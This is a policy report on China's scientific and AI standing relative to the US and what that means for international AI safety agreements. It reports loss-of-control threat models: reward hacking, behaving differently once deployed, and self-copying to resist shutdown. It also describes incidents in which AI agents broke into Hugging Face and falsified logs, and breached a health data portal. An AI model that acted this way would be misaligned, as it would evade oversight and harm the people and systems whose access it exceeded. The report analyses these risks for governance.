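# China's rise as a scientific power and the prospects for international AI safety agreements

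## What an AI safety agreement could be, and why China's position might matter

An AI safety agreement is a joint commitment between states to reduce the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence. The term covers anything from a hotline for reporting accidents to a treaty that limits how large a model anyone may train. The United States and China matter most to any such agreement because American companies build the frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) and Chinese companies build the next most capable. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, as ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026) reported.

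China has become the world's largest producer of AI research. Observers disagree about whether this makes an agreement more likely, less likely or neither, partly because "China's rise" can refer to its science or to its AI models. Agreements also differ in what they require, so the same rise could make it easier to agree on a hotline but harder to agree on a cap on training.

### Dangers that cross borders

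Cyberattack is the most concrete danger. In a controlled test in autumn 2026, the research organisation Epoch AI had GLM 5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, attack the Firefox browser. The model built working exploits for six versions for about $1,000 each, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. It studied security patches that had not yet reached users and worked backwards to the flaws they repair. Anyone can download an open-weight model's trained parameters and run it, and nobody can recall it after release. The safeguards American companies put on their own products don't protect a Firefox user from an attacker who runs GLM. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported that the best open-weight model scores about as well in cybersecurity as the top closed models did six or seven months earlier, so abilities that one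 company keeps behind safeguards may soon be free to download.

AI help with biological weapons raises a similar problem. Xiao (2026), in *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters*, an article from Tsinghua University in Beijing, describes the worry that AI could give small groups, or even individuals, capabilities that once required an advanced state laboratory. Dario Amodei (2026), chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, points out in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that whether a model will help such a group depends on the safeguards its developer chose and how the developer tested them. A would-be attacker can pick the least careful developer in any country, and an epidemic would spread to other countries.

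Loss of human control means that an AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend and that they can no longer stop it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes how this could happen. Developers train a model by rewarding behaviour that approximates what they want, and capable models often find unintended ways to get the reward. Developers also cannot tell from good behaviour in training why a model behaves well, so it may act differently once deployed. Almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources and without being switched off, so a very capable system would have a reason to resist its developers, for instance by copying itself across the internet.

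A mild version of this has already happened. In July 2026, during a safety exercise, nearly 700 autonomous agents running on OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and falsified logs to try to hide their activity. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal, which no Australian rule for Australian developers would have prevented. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports both cases. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) fears that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over much of the internet through a network of hijacked computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. This is one executive's forecast, though Amodei acknowledges that similar, less severe incidents occurred at Anthropic.

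It is unclear how seriously governments take these risks. After talks with China in September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent named uncontrollable agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons as threats that call for shared protocols, according to Qazinform's *US, China agree to establish AI security framework ahead of Washington summit*. The same month, President Trump called fear of AI a "hoax", according to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* Researchers are also divided. In a 2023 survey that Rendall and colleagues cite, forty percent of AI researchers saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043.

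Xiao notes that governments may struggle to tell a malfunction from a deliberate attack. A runaway Chinese AI agent in an American power grid, or an American agent in a Chinese one, could start a crisis that neither government wanted, even if the malfunction itself was not catastrophic.

### Two meanings of China's rise

Scientific standing is a country's place in world research, as publications, citations and talent measure it. The model gap is the number of months by which the best public Chinese model trails the best public American one. China ranks first in AI research by both papers and citations, according to the Stanford University figures in Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows*. Its best models are still about six to seven months behind on the estimate in ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, and Tom's Hardware's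 *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* warned in late November 2026 that the distance could grow to nine. (The near-zero gap in Business Today's headline rests on a comparison from March, before the newest American models.)

A country can lead in research and trail in models because a frontier model requires compute as well as ideas. Compute is the computing power, mostly from specialised chips, that companies use to train and run AI. According to Bogaart and colleagues, 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. The US government tries to preserve this gap through export controls, which are limits on selling chips, chip-making tools or models abroad.

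Chinese companies can partly catch up through distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs to copy some of its abilities. In September 2026, three US agencies accused six Chinese firms of doing this in "malicious campaigns", and China called the accusation groundless, according to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. Distillation makes the gap between American and Chinese models a less reliable measure of China's own strength, since some of China's apparent progress may depend on continued American progress.

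Much of the argument about agreements depends on parity, meaning that neither country can count on staying ahead of the other. Two countries could be at parity even if their models' test scores differ. A country six months ahead could be at parity with its rival if it has good reason to expect to be overtaken, but not if the rival can only follow. China's scientific standing could bring parity closer if Chinese talent turns into better models, but a lead in published papers is not enough to establish parity.

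### Four kinds of agreement

Proposed agreements range from modest to very demanding. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) sets out a plan for the United States and China that covers most of this range in stages, from secure channels between senior officials, to advance notice of major training runs, to a formal treaty banning training above a set threshold. According to The New Indian Express, Amodei also has a series of increasingly demanding agreements with China in mind, starting with a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons and ending with a full pause.

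Dialogue and incident warning are the least demanding forms of agreement, but they still impose some burdens. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy at the advisory firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that each government would first need domestic rules requiring its major AI companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one tells the other, and probably hire technical staff to run the channel. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution gave the example of an accidental AI-driven cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. A government that reports such an attack admits that one of its companies lost control of a system, and may reveal how. Triolo thinks the channel will last only if the two sides can protect that kind of information. Neither side has to give up any capability, however, and scientific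 standing matters little, because a country should be included if its models can cause harm abroad or its hospitals can suffer such harm.

Common safety standards are more demanding. These are tests, thresholds or practices that developers in both countries would follow. For example, developers might have to check before release whether a model gives useful help to someone trying to make a pathogen. Xiao proposes joint discussions on evaluation and safety testing. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, wants Washington to use its AI dialogue with Beijing to draft joint guidelines on the risks of rapid capability growth and to prepare means of verification. A common standard requires a government to accept foreign influence over rules for its own industry and to hold back a product that fails. A good test of what a model could do for an attacker also reveals the model's capabilities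 to the tester.

Scientific standing should matter most in writing standards for testing AI models. There is no settled way yet to measure whether a model is deceiving its testers, so writing a standard requires research. A country with many of the field's researchers can improve that standard, or write a rival one and expect others to adopt it.

Pacing means deliberately slowing the development of more capable AI so that safety work can keep up. Longer testing before release, ChinaTalk points out, does not slow the growth of capabilities inside the companies. The idea of pacing gained ground in July 2026, when more than 1,300 employees of American frontier AI companies signed a letter asking their government to support an international effort to build tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, by Fist and Khan, examines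 the letter. The worry is that AI could design its own successors faster than people can check them. Amodei distinguishes pacing from a halt, since companies would keep training models but take enough time to make each one safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had.

Agreed pacing requires both governments to slow the development of a technology they regard as a source of wealth and military power. Each must also believe that the other has slowed down, which is hard to confirm. The New Indian Express contrasts pacing with the SALT agreements of the Cold War, which capped missiles that satellites could count. A data centre where an AI system is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where it is answering users' questions. The gap between the two countries' models probably matters more here than the number of papers each publishes, because the leading country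 risks its lead by slowing down, and the other would remain behind if both slowed equally.

Verified limits on training are the kind of agreement that would require states to give up the most. States would cap the compute anyone may use to train a model and add verification, the means by which one party checks that another is keeping the agreement. The measures in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* include gathering chips into known places, monitoring chip production and use, and restricting some research. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes a version in which states add monitoring features to a large share of their data-centre chips. If a state refused to show compliance, others would retaliate, most likely by ceasing to comply themselves. The chips would not enforce the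 agreement. A government that signed would expose the workings of some of its most sensitive facilities, and an American government would also put its technological lead at risk. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) argues that a shock on the scale of the Cuban missile crisis can push even rivals into quick and deep cooperation, but that they might still cooperate only if each could check on the other.

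Such limits would fall most heavily on the countries with the most chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a scenario in which an American company builds a system able to do almost all remote work while the United States holds about 80% of the world's AI chips. China, afraid of what comes next, threatens war. The two countries settle on an agreement in which inspectors mostly monitor the United States, because China has little compute to monitor, and China may get access to older American models in return. China's bargaining power in this scenario comes from its ability to wage war, not from its research output. Restrictions on research, by contrast, would fall heavily on a country whose strength lies in its researchers, and that country's consent would matter more.

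### Three views and what divides them

One view is that parity between the US and China makes agreement possible, since a country that cannot count on winning has reason to accept limits that also bind its rival. Another is that restraint depends on an American lead, because democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead. Amodei makes this argument in a passage that Qian quotes and disputes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*. A third view is that the size of the gap doesn't matter, because Beijing would break its promises or nobody could tell whether it had kept them.

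These views differ first on what a country wants while it is catching up. The Straits Times reported that Beijing has objected to measures that could restrict its ability to catch up. Equal limits on both sides could look like another such measure. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, told a panel that China is close enough to believe it can catch up and that this complicates talks, according to VOA. Those who hope parity will make agreement easier can accept that and reply that the obstacle shrinks once China has caught up. China Books Review's *Before parity* reaches the opposite conclusion, that the United States has only a short time to shape norms and should do so before China matches American strength.

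It is also unclear whether a country with a lead would use it to make AI safer. Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead the United States would need to be before it could comfortably slow down, and nobody had a clear answer. The policies on offer implied that a larger lead is always better. If so, the United States would try to protect its lead instead of using it to allow time for caution. Much depends on whether leaders care more about winning the race or about the dangers of AI. Rendall and colleagues argue that no state has an interest in its rival losing control of a superintelligent system, but they also quote Trump's declaration that whoever wins AI wins.

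The Center for American Progress, a think tank in Washington, argues that an agreement requires mutual self-interest but not mutual trust. That answers the third view only if a country would lose more by breaking the agreement than by keeping it. For pacing or limits on training, this means the other side has to be able to detect cheating.

ChinaTalk questions whether the United States needs an agreement to slow down at all. If American companies released new models later, Chinese companies would have less to learn from, and the gap might hardly change. This is a serious argument about who stays ahead, but staying ahead gives less protection against dangers that cross borders. An American lead does not make Chinese models any safer, and one that is half a year behind the frontier has already proved able to break into a browser.

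## How far China's scientific rise reaches into frontier AI

Whether the United States leads China, and by how much, depends on the measure. China is ahead in published science. It trails on tests of AI models, by a few percent when the gap is measured in scores and by as much as most of a year when it is measured in time. The United States also has many times China's computing power.

### Scientific output

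The best-known evidence of China's rise is the Nature Index, Springer Nature's database of who writes the articles in a selection of respected journals. Its main metric, Share, divides credit for each article equally among its authors. If three of a paper's four authors work at Chinese institutions and one at an American institution, China receives 0.75 and the United States 0.25. Under a cruder metric, Count, each country would receive 1. To compare years, the compilers use adjusted Share, which corrects for changes in the total number of articles.

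China's adjusted Share grew by 22.4% from 2024 to 2025, while the second-ranked United States saw growth of 4.2%, according to Nature Index (2026). Nine of the ten highest-ranked institutions are Chinese, and the tenth is Harvard. The United States still leads in health sciences and social sciences. The Chinese Academy of Sciences is the top institution in most other fields. In *Data released in this year’s independent Nature Index Research Leaders tables* (2025), the index's chief editor, Simon Baker, named chemistry and the physical sciences as areas where China is far ahead of the United States.

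Under the rules used until 2026, China's Share for 2024 was 32,122, about 45% higher than the American Share of 22,083. The index's compilers then added 17 applied-science journals, one conference and 15 social-science journals, after a survey of more than 4,000 researchers on where they would publish their most significant work. They also began to classify each article by its own subject instead of its journal's. They recalculated 2024 under the new rules, so the growth figure of 22.4% uses the same method for both years, but the old Share of 32,122 is not comparable with Shares in the new tables.

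The index's compilers warn against judging research quality by these metrics alone and say that data, software and intellectual property should also be considered. These omissions are large for AI, because a frontier model is itself software and the companies that build such models keep many of their methods secret. The index also covers only one conference, although AI researchers present much of their best work at conferences. It is good evidence that China can do advanced research on a huge scale, but weak evidence about who can build the best model.

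The same split appears in figures for AI alone. According to Stanford University figures summarised in Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026), China accounts for 41% of the top AI papers but produced only 30 notable AI models to America's 50.

### The model gap

Analysts can measure the model gap in months by finding how long ago an American model first matched the best current Chinese model. Epoch AI does this with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one scale. In July 2025 the Chinese technology company Alibaba released a version of its Qwen3 model that scored 145. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had scored 144 in March and OpenAI's o3 had scored 147 in April, so Qwen3 was three or four months behind. New models from the Chinese companies Moonshot AI and DeepSeek in November and December also scored about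 145, but by then Google had reached 154. Because Chinese scores had barely changed, the gap had roughly doubled in five months. From 2023 to the end of 2025, Epoch AI found an average gap of seven months, ranging from four to 14.

Part of this movement occurs because each company releases a major model only every few months. The Qwen3 example also shows that the answer depends on whether one compares a Chinese model with the American model just above or just below it. The analyst scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, prefers to fit a smooth curve to each side's results and measure the distance between the curves.

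All of these methods look backward, measuring how long ago the leader was at the follower's current level. A government deciding whether it can safely slow down wants to know how long the other side will need to reach today's frontier. *How far behind are open models?* distinguishes the two questions and notes that analysts can answer only the backward-looking one for current models. The answers can differ considerably. According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, were on average four months, or 8 points on the index, behind the best closed models in the first months of 2026, and the frontier had been rising by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that pace, a developer would need about seven months to gain 8 points. The backward-looking gap was shorter because American companies had gained those 8 points unusually fast.

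By autumn 2026 the usual estimate put China's best AI models six to seven months behind the frontier, but press reports have mixed up two measurements. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives that figure only for cybersecurity and for one Chinese model, Zhipu AI's GLM-5.3, but Tom's Hardware presented it as a gap in general ability. For general ability, 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that thinks Chinese competition is a poor reason not to slow AI down, puts China's best models six and a half months behind across dozens of tests.

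Government testers have reached similar figures. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GLM-5.2, which Zhipu AI released in June 2026. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model matched the overall ability of an OpenAI model from December 2025, a gap of six months. Two months before that release, CAISI had placed DeepSeek's V4 Pro about eight months behind. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* questioned the agency's claim in the spring that the gap was widening. It suggested that the agency probably had a political agenda and noted that independent measurements showed a roughly constant gap. CAISI's later result for GLM-5.2 was more favourable to China, which counts somewhat against the suspicion of bias.

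The gap looks much smaller when measured in percent. The Next Web's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* reported that Bloomberg Intelligence put Chinese models 6% behind American ones in June 2026, down from 9% in May and 10–15% over the previous year. The figure fell to about 3% after DeepSeek released a new model in September, according to *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) in the state-owned newspaper China Daily. In the same article, Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University estimated the gap at two to three months.

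The testing company Artificial Analysis gives a very different picture. According to figures published by Tom's Hardware, the best public American model in November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, scored 65 on the company's Intelligence Index. That was 38% higher than the 47 scored by the best Chinese one, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro.

The choice of tests explains much of the disagreement. In CAISI's trials, GLM-5.2 solved 98.6% of a set of competition mathematics problems, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved all of them. GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and GPT-5.5 scored 78% on rewriting software tools in another programming language. No model can score above 100%, so a weaker model catches up with a stronger one on easy tests even if the gap is widening on harder work. An average that includes many easy tests will therefore show a gap of a few percent. Exame's *Modelos chineses reduzem distância para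 os EUA ao menor nível histórico* (2026) similarly reports that GLM-5.2 scored 81 against 85 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 in command-line tests, but only 13 against 26 in long programming projects.

Chinese models also tend to do better on tests with public questions. Havard Tveit Ihle of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment found them four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten months behind on private ones, according to Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment*. Tveit Ihle suspects that Chinese developers "teach to the test", possibly without meaning to. CAISI's results fit this explanation. GLM-5.2 was much closer to its American rivals on a well-known public test of software repair than on the agency's unpublished software test. But the unpublished test is also harder, so secrecy may explain only part of the difference.

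Two fair assessments of Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, reached very different results. ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) reported that Artificial Analysis ranked it third in the world in July 2026. The same month, British and American government testers had it attempt a simulated attack on a corporate network. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it completed 17 of the 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models. In a separate set of 41 tasks, it never gained full control of the target program, while the strongest American models did so in about 20.

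Chinese models gained ground on most measures until late summer and have probably lost some since. The clearest sign is that Kimi K3 had dropped to ninth in the Artificial Analysis ranking by mid-September, as American companies released new models. On the company's tests, the best American model scored about 17% above the best Chinese one in June and 38% above it in November. Part of that increase arose because the company now also gives weight to how often a model invents facts, and Chinese models do worse on this measure. The Bloomberg figure of 3% predates the American releases of November, so it cannot show whether the trend has turned.

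In cybersecurity the record is mixed. Jack Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, quoted the British government's AI Security Institute as finding open-weight models four to seven months behind in mid-2026, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Barry's later figure of six to seven months is at the upper end of that range, but it comes from different tests. Some evidence also suggests that Chinese companies are still following quickly. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) reported that K3.1 Pro matched an American closed model within 93 days on another index, though catching up with one American model that quickly is easier than catching up with the best one.

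### Compute, money and people

The United States and China differ most in compute. 80,000 Hours puts the American advantage at about 16 to one. Epoch AI's figures for the distribution of the world's AI compute since 2022 imply about seven to one. Any such ratio depends on how one counts chips that Chinese companies rent abroad or smuggle in. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI together, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026).

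China cannot easily make up the difference with its own factories. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, builds the most advanced chip-making machines, and the American and Dutch governments have blocked their sale to China since 2019. China also produces too little of the very fast memory that AI chips need. 80,000 Hours reports that Huawei, the leading Chinese chip designer, could use Chinese-made memory in only about 16% of its AI chips in 2026. Huawei's next AI chip is also weaker than Nvidia's Rubin, performing up to two quadrillion operations a second compared with up to 50 quadrillion, according to Tom's Hardware.

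Chinese companies therefore depend heavily on American chips, which 80,000 Hours expects to supply about two-thirds of Chinese AI compute by the end of 2027. They buy some of these chips legally and get others through smuggling, but renting is the largest source. US rules stopped Nvidia from selling its best chips to Chinese companies but did not stop them from renting the same chips abroad. In 2025 four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives, because sending their training data online to the servers they had rented there could have taken months. The US Commerce Department has since tightened its rules on rentals, and Zhipu AI has reportedly delayed new models as a result.

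The gap in spending is smaller, though still wide. The Korea Times' *China-US AI investment gap narrower than figures suggest* reports projections for 2026 by a research team affiliated with the China Finance 40 Forum, a Chinese think tank. The team expects China to spend about $220 billion on AI, roughly a quarter of the $840 billion it expects the United States to spend. The Chinese total consists of $160 billion in capital expenditure and $60 billion for training and running models. The more common comparison counts only capital spending by large technology companies, and by that measure China spends about one-eighth as much as the United States. The team prefers the broader count because it thinks the narrow one exaggerates China's weakness. Because of export controls, Chinese companies cannot always buy better chips with extra money.

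China's scientific standing should help it most in AI by supplying talent. More than half of the world's top AI researchers took their first degree in China, according to 80,000 Hours, and a growing number stay there to work. Many of the others contribute to American AI research. Researchers of Chinese origin made up 35.7% of the top AI researchers in the United States in 2025, according to figures Qian cites while arguing that American fear of China exceeds what the evidence supports. Of 100 such researchers at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025.

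That last figure shows that few established researchers go back. It does not cover younger graduates who never leave China, and their number could grow even if every researcher now in California stayed. For now, Chinese companies struggle to compete for people. Qian puts their salaries at roughly an eighth of American ones, and a shortage of chips leaves researchers less free to try out ideas. At the end of 2025, DeepSeek had about one-twentieth as many staff as Anthropic. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but this does not remove the shortage of chips.

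The table sets the main measures side by side.

| What is counted | China | United States | China's position | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank in high-quality research output, 2025 | First | Second | Ahead | Nature Index |
| Average test performance, September 2026 | About 3% lower | – | Close | China Daily, from Bloomberg Intelligence |
| Time lag across dozens of tests, autumn 2026 | About 6.5 months | – | Months behind | 80,000 Hours |
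| Artificial Analysis score, November 2026 | 47 | 65 | Well behind | Tom's Hardware |
| Projected AI spending, 2026 | $220 billion | $840 billion | Far behind | The Korea Times |
| AI compute, as a ratio | 1 | About 16 | Very far behind | 80,000 Hours |

### How much China owes to distillation

China is six and a half months behind the United States in frontier AI, though it has only a sixteenth of the compute. 80,000 Hours cites an estimate that the compute gap alone would put China about 13 months behind. Some researchers and most American officials think distillation accounts for the difference.

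Distillation is a common technique in which a developer trains a model on a stronger model's answers and, where possible, its reasoning. American developers of open-weight models use it too. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) uses the term "adversarial distillation" only when someone gains unauthorised access to American models on a large scale, for instance with false credentials, to build models for a foreign adversary.

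There is substantial evidence that Chinese companies have tried to distill American models, although most of it comes from their American competitors. Helen Toner (2026), an AI policy researcher, told the US Senate that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had all published information about such attempts. In the most detailed account, Anthropic traced more than 16 million exchanges with its models to over 24,000 accounts used by DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax. Anthropic later attributed more than 151 million messages in three months to Alibaba, according to 80,000 Hours. Several leading Chinese developers deny that their progress comes from distillation.

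It is harder to establish how much these companies gained from distillation. The Institute for Progress estimated that it closes roughly half of the gap between American and Chinese models, which 80,000 Hours compares to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips. That would fit with testers observing a gap of six and a half months, rather than the 13 months expected from differences in compute. But Chinese engineers have also been good at getting more out of fewer chips, as 80,000 Hours acknowledges, and they can read the research that American scientists publish. These advantages could explain part of the difference, in which case distillation would explain less of it.

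In *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, the AI researcher Beren (2026) argues that Chinese progress would not stop or slow substantially without access to American models. Beren thinks training on a stronger model's answers is an efficient way to give a new model its first ability to reason, but is far from the main driver of Chinese progress. Message counts cannot settle this, because they measure how much a company copied, not how good its model would have been without copying.

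The White House's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot AI of distilling one of Anthropic's models to build Kimi K3. Test results offer some indirect evidence for this. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* argues that the model's poor results in cybersecurity support the accusation. The reasoning may be that American companies restrict what their public models will do in cyberattacks, so anyone who copied those models would get little help there. But a company that trained its model independently and paid little attention to hacking would get the same poor results.

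A better but imperfect test is under way. Anthropic strengthened its defences against distillation in October 2026, and American companies increasingly hide their models' reasoning, which is reportedly causing difficulties for DeepSeek. The forecast in Tom's Hardware that the gap could reach nine months assumes that such measures work. If the gap does grow, however, the tighter rules on renting chips will be an equally plausible cause.

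The answer affects whether China can reach parity, because distillation can bring a company close to the frontier but is unlikely to take it past the models it copies. If Beren is right, Chinese developers could keep advancing without American models to learn from, and China's strength in research would then be a better guide to how far they will get.

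## The view that near-equality makes agreement possible

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model that matched OpenAI's o1, and many Americans concluded that their country had to race harder. Goldstein and Salib (2025) argued in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race* that if China had really caught up, both countries instead had more reason to call off the race. They doubted that it had, since OpenAI had already announced a stronger model.

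### Why a close race favours a truce

Goldstein, a philosopher, and Salib, a legal scholar, compare the AI race to a ten-mile footrace in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser dies. A runner who starts half a mile from the finish may reasonably race an opponent who has all ten miles to go. Two runners at the same starting line would do better to cancel the race, because neither can be confident of surviving it. The winner of the AI race could gain lasting economic and military dominance, and the loser could be permanently dominated. A country that fears this outcome should become less willing to race as the two sides become more evenly matched.

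Suppose, for illustration, that winning the race is worth 100 to each country, losing is worth −200, and a truce is worth 0 because it preserves the present balance. If a country's chance of winning is *p*, racing is worth 100*p* − 200(1 − *p*), or 300*p* − 200, so the country prefers racing to a truce only if *p* is more than two thirds. The two countries' chances add up to one, so both prefer the truce only when each has between a one-third and a two-thirds chance of winning.

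If the two countries are equally likely to win, racing is worth −50 to each, so both want a truce. If one has a 90% chance of winning, racing is worth 70 to that country and −170 to its rival, so only the rival wants a truce.

The range changes a great deal with the assumptions:

| Change to the example | Chance of winning at which both sides prefer a truce |
|---|---|
| No change | 33–67% |
| Losing costs only 100 | None |
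| Losing costs 900 | 10–90% |
| A truce is worth 25 to each side | 25–75% |
| Racing carries a 10% risk of a disaster that costs each side 200 | 26–74% |

The argument therefore works only if losing would hurt a country more than winning would help it, or if there is some other reason to avoid a race. Goldstein and Salib offer several such reasons. Both countries could enjoy faster growth and better medicine without either dominating the other, which makes a truce worth more than zero. A hurried race also increases the risk of losing control of AI. A country that is falling behind may attack before its rival's lead becomes permanent, so racing is dangerous for the leader too.

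However, the two sides don't need to be nearly equal if losing is bad enough. With a loss of 900, even a country with an 85% chance of winning would take the truce. Greater fear of AI could do as much as Chinese progress to make an agreement attractive to Washington.

Nobody knows the true odds, so governments must also act on their own estimates. An American government that looked at China's lag in models and compute might put its own chance of winning at 80% and refuse a truce. If each government believed it had a 70% chance, both would race, although they could not both be right. Both governments can more easily remain this optimistic in a close contest, because the evidence does not clearly favour either side.

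Even if both countries prefer a truce, each may be tempted to cheat. In the example, a country that signed at even odds and secretly carried on might raise its chance of winning to 90%, which would be worth 70 instead of 0. Babic and Wong (2026) are more hopeful because they think AI competition resembles a stag hunt, a game in which hunters can catch a stag only by working together, though each could catch a rabbit alone. Nobody gains by deserting a hunt that the others have joined, so cooperation lasts as long as each hunter expects it from the rest. The game describes incident warning well, because cheating there brings little advantage. It fits pacing less well, because a country that secretly kept going could gain a large lead. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, finds that mutual cooperation brings the most growth but that a single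 round of the game ends in mutual sabotage.

### Sharing the technology instead of limiting it

Goldstein and Salib (2025) want a truce without a pause in AI development. In *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, they call AI disarmament a "nonstarter". A country that builds fewer missiles can spend the money on housing or schools, but a country that gives up advanced AI also gives up its civilian benefits. Unlike missiles, AI models can be copied at almost no cost, so if the leader shared its best model, the laggard would catch up at once.

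A promise to share models would not be credible, because either country could keep a better one secret. Goldstein and Salib therefore propose that the two governments jointly fund the best AI laboratory in the world, formed by merging a leading company from each side. Each country would receive the laboratory's models, adapted to its own politics and values. As long as the laboratory stayed at the frontier, neither country would need to worry much about the other's remaining companies. The two countries would also split the compute for running models roughly equally, since the best model is of little use to a country that can run only a few copies.

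That last condition shows how much the plan depends on near-equality. If the United States has 16 times China's compute, it holds about 94% of the two countries' total and would have to give up almost half of that total in an equal split. If the two countries had equal compute, the United States would give up nothing.

The plan might also do less for safety than Goldstein and Salib hope. They expect a joint laboratory to be more careful, because neither government would fear falling behind the other. But the laboratory would have to stay ahead of every private company and any secret national project, so it could not slow down much unless these rivals did too.

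### Why a weaker country may refuse limits

Parity could also matter because a country has little reason to discuss limits on a capability it does not have. A cap at today's frontier would stop a country that is behind from catching up, and that country would have no comparable restraint to offer in return. *Before parity*, the China Books Review essay, applies this reasoning to Mythos, an Anthropic model so good at finding software flaws that the company at first gave access only to selected institutions. The essay compares China's position to the Soviet Union's in nuclear history and concludes that credible talks on governance and control must wait until Beijing has comparable capabilities.

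The essay nevertheless recommends narrower deals in the meantime. When a model crosses a defined capability threshold, its developer would give defenders time to repair their systems. Beijing would promise to do the same if a Chinese model overtook the American ones. In return for Chinese restraint, Anthropic's engineers could use Mythos to look for flaws in the software of important Chinese firms. The promise would require little of China today, but much more if China took the lead.

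Chinese military writing gives the bargaining argument some support. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, McGuire reports that leading Chinese strategists describe arms control as a "struggle" that great powers use to protect their advantages. McGuire sees China's hope of catching up as the obstacle to an agreement, and wants to widen the American lead until Beijing fears unrestrained American AI more than it dislikes limits. Domino Theory's *How Chip Export Controls Might Factor Into the U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue* describes a split between experts who think safety talks require tighter chip controls and those who think they require looser ones.

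The truce calculation suggests that widening the gap would make China keener on a truce but the United States less keen. According to Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*, some Chinese observers already believe that Washington seeks negotiations when its technological lead is small and turns to pressure when it is overwhelming.

China's closeness to the United States in AI has changed at least one American's view of a treaty. Jeremie Harris, an AI policy analyst known as a China hawk, said in July 2026 that a treaty with China would have to be considered, according to NonZero's *The coming US-China rapprochement*. The US government had just kept two powerful models off the market while it assessed their risks. Harris thought this caution was reasonable but expected China to exploit it if it became routine. The United States would then need either a verifiable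 treaty or a campaign to damage China's ability to build AI, which Harris called "sub-threshold warfare". His reasoning depends on a small gap, because a rival that was years behind could not gain much from a delay of a few weeks, but the same small gap can evidently also be a reason for sabotage.

The claim that credible talks must wait for parity is too strong. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from an American research institute, finds that China has signalled willingness to engage on AI governance since at least 2017. In 2024, when its models were still behind, China agreed with the United States that humans must control any decision to use nuclear weapons. However, China gives up little by making public statements, and the nuclear agreement does not limit how capable Chinese AI may become. A more defensible argument is that a country that is behind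 may discuss dangers and accept limits on particular uses, but has good reason to refuse limits on capability.

### A rivalry without an overall winner

Colin Kahl, who ran policy at the Pentagon under President Biden, does not expect either country to win the AI race outright. In *The Myth of the AI Race* (Foreign Affairs, 2026), he predicts "an asymmetric form of AI bipolarity". American companies would keep their lead in the most advanced AI services, while Chinese companies would spread slightly weaker but cheaper technology around the world and build AI into machines and factories. In an interview, *Peril and Promise in the U.S.-China AI Race* (Chivvis and Kahl, 2025), he gives the example of industrial robots, of which China installed about 300,000 in 2024, compared with about 35,000 in the United States.

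Goldstein and Salib's argument requires China to have a serious chance of winning the race for the best AI. Kahl's requires only that each country be strong in areas where the other cannot easily displace it, which is close to the present situation. If neither can expect a final victory, each will have to live with the other's AI for a long time, so Kahl concludes that Washington should work with Beijing to manage the risks they share.

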